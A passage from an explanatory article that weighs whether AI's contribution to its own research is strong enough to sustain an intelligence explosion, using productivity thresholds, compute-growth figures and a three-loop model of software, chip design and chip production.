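The acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1, which is equivalent to a returns exponent above one. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, doubling efficiency would add enough capability to roughly double research effort, which would just keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

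For a rough estimate of the real figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that gain built up evenly over the 16 points, each point added 9 per cent to productivity, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. According to the paper, even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

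They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. AI plainly helps researchers more now than it did in early 2025, so the most recent points must have raised productivity by more than the average. In the extreme case, where the first 12 points added nothing to productivity and the last four produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those four would have raised it by 41 per cent, far above the threshold.

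The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate the authors list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing much faster than the authors assume, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

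Two of the researchers who wrote the paper acknowledge this in a July note for METR (2026), calling the calibration "very loose" and saying they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging whether an explosion is near. The third number matters most, and AI companies could estimate it by giving some research teams a better model than others and comparing their progress.

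### What a steady trend can hide

The Epoch index could rise steadily even if AI contributed a lot to progress. Suppose each index point takes twice as much research as it did a year ago, and AI has doubled what researchers get done. The index would still rise at the same rate, but without AI it would rise half as fast. World Commerce Review's article *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between the drag of diminishing returns and the push of recursive self-improvement. A steady rate could mean that both forces are weak, or that both are strong and balance each other.

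AI may also be doing the easiest research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches fills many baskets on the first day, but it saves the farmer little work on the apples at the top. Similarly, an agent that can find only the easier improvements speeds up progress briefly, and progress then slows again unless later agents can find harder ones.

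Growing inputs make the trend even harder to interpret. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it grew about elevenfold in the two years to September 2026. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, tripling the computing power used for training adds about 7 index points a year, and tripling algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. Together they account for 14 points, almost all of the observed rise. The match is partly circular, because both the trend and the effect of computing power on it were estimated from Epoch's data. But it suggests that about half of the steady rise depends on companies buying ever more chips, which they can't do forever.

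This weakens both the case for Kurzweil and the case against Good. A smooth curve is stronger evidence for Kurzweil's law if it comes from tools that help make better tools than if it comes from investors tripling their spending each year, though Kurzweil would count that spending as part of the process.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model that compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. A system can start to amplify its own progress before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without this amplification. Because companies also learn from one another, the whole industry could sustain an acceleration even if no single company could, and measurements inside one company would not show it.

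A slowdown in chip purchases would make a better test. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and shortages of electricity or money could stop more. If computing power levelled off and the index kept climbing at 15 points a year, something else would have to be driving the roughly half of that growth that had come from more computing power, and research done by AI would be the obvious candidate. If the index slowed to 7 points a year or less, Good's loop would look weak, at least for the machines of that time. The test would still be imperfect, because researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones.

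### Which part of Good's loop could close first

Good wrote about machines designing machines as though it were a single activity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides it into three feedback loops. It also estimates the chance that each loop on its own would make progress accelerate, assuming AI does all the work and nothing such as regulation or war gets in the way.

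| Loop | What AI does | Main delay in each round | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and print enough chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

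They expect the software loop to close first because all of its work happens on computers, and AI companies already have the data and can watch their own researchers. Chip designers work for other companies and learn much of their craft from experienced colleagues, so training an AI to replace them is harder. Chip production also needs robots that can mine, build and repair, and robotics has improved slowly.

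The feedback loop in AI software is the most likely to close first, but also the least likely to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the thinking that goes into AI software yields about 1.2 doublings of output, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the figure is below 1, progress slows again after the first boost from automation. In chip technology, doubling all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law give almost the same ratio, which suggests that a growing supply of AI researchers could speed up chip design considerably.

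The software loop could also stall partway. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may improve some algorithms much more than others, leaving the rest as a bottleneck. AI might also become very good at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the slower, vaguer work of finding new approaches. The loop would then speed up progress in programming and mathematics but have little effect on most of the economy.

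The software loop may be too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but Davidson and colleagues give a 75 per cent chance that it would do so together with chip technology, and 90 per cent with all three loops. Each added loop makes an acceleration more likely but slower to start, because each round of improvement takes longer. Good's argument could therefore be right, but on a timescale closer to Kurzweil's.

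Kurzweil's curve would be a poor guide to the start of such an explosion. It tracks the price-performance of chips, so the explosion would affect it only once AI began to improve their design or manufacture. A software explosion would first appear as a rise in algorithmic efficiency that extra staff and chips could not explain. With a new model every three months, several rounds of improvement could pass before the price of computing changed.
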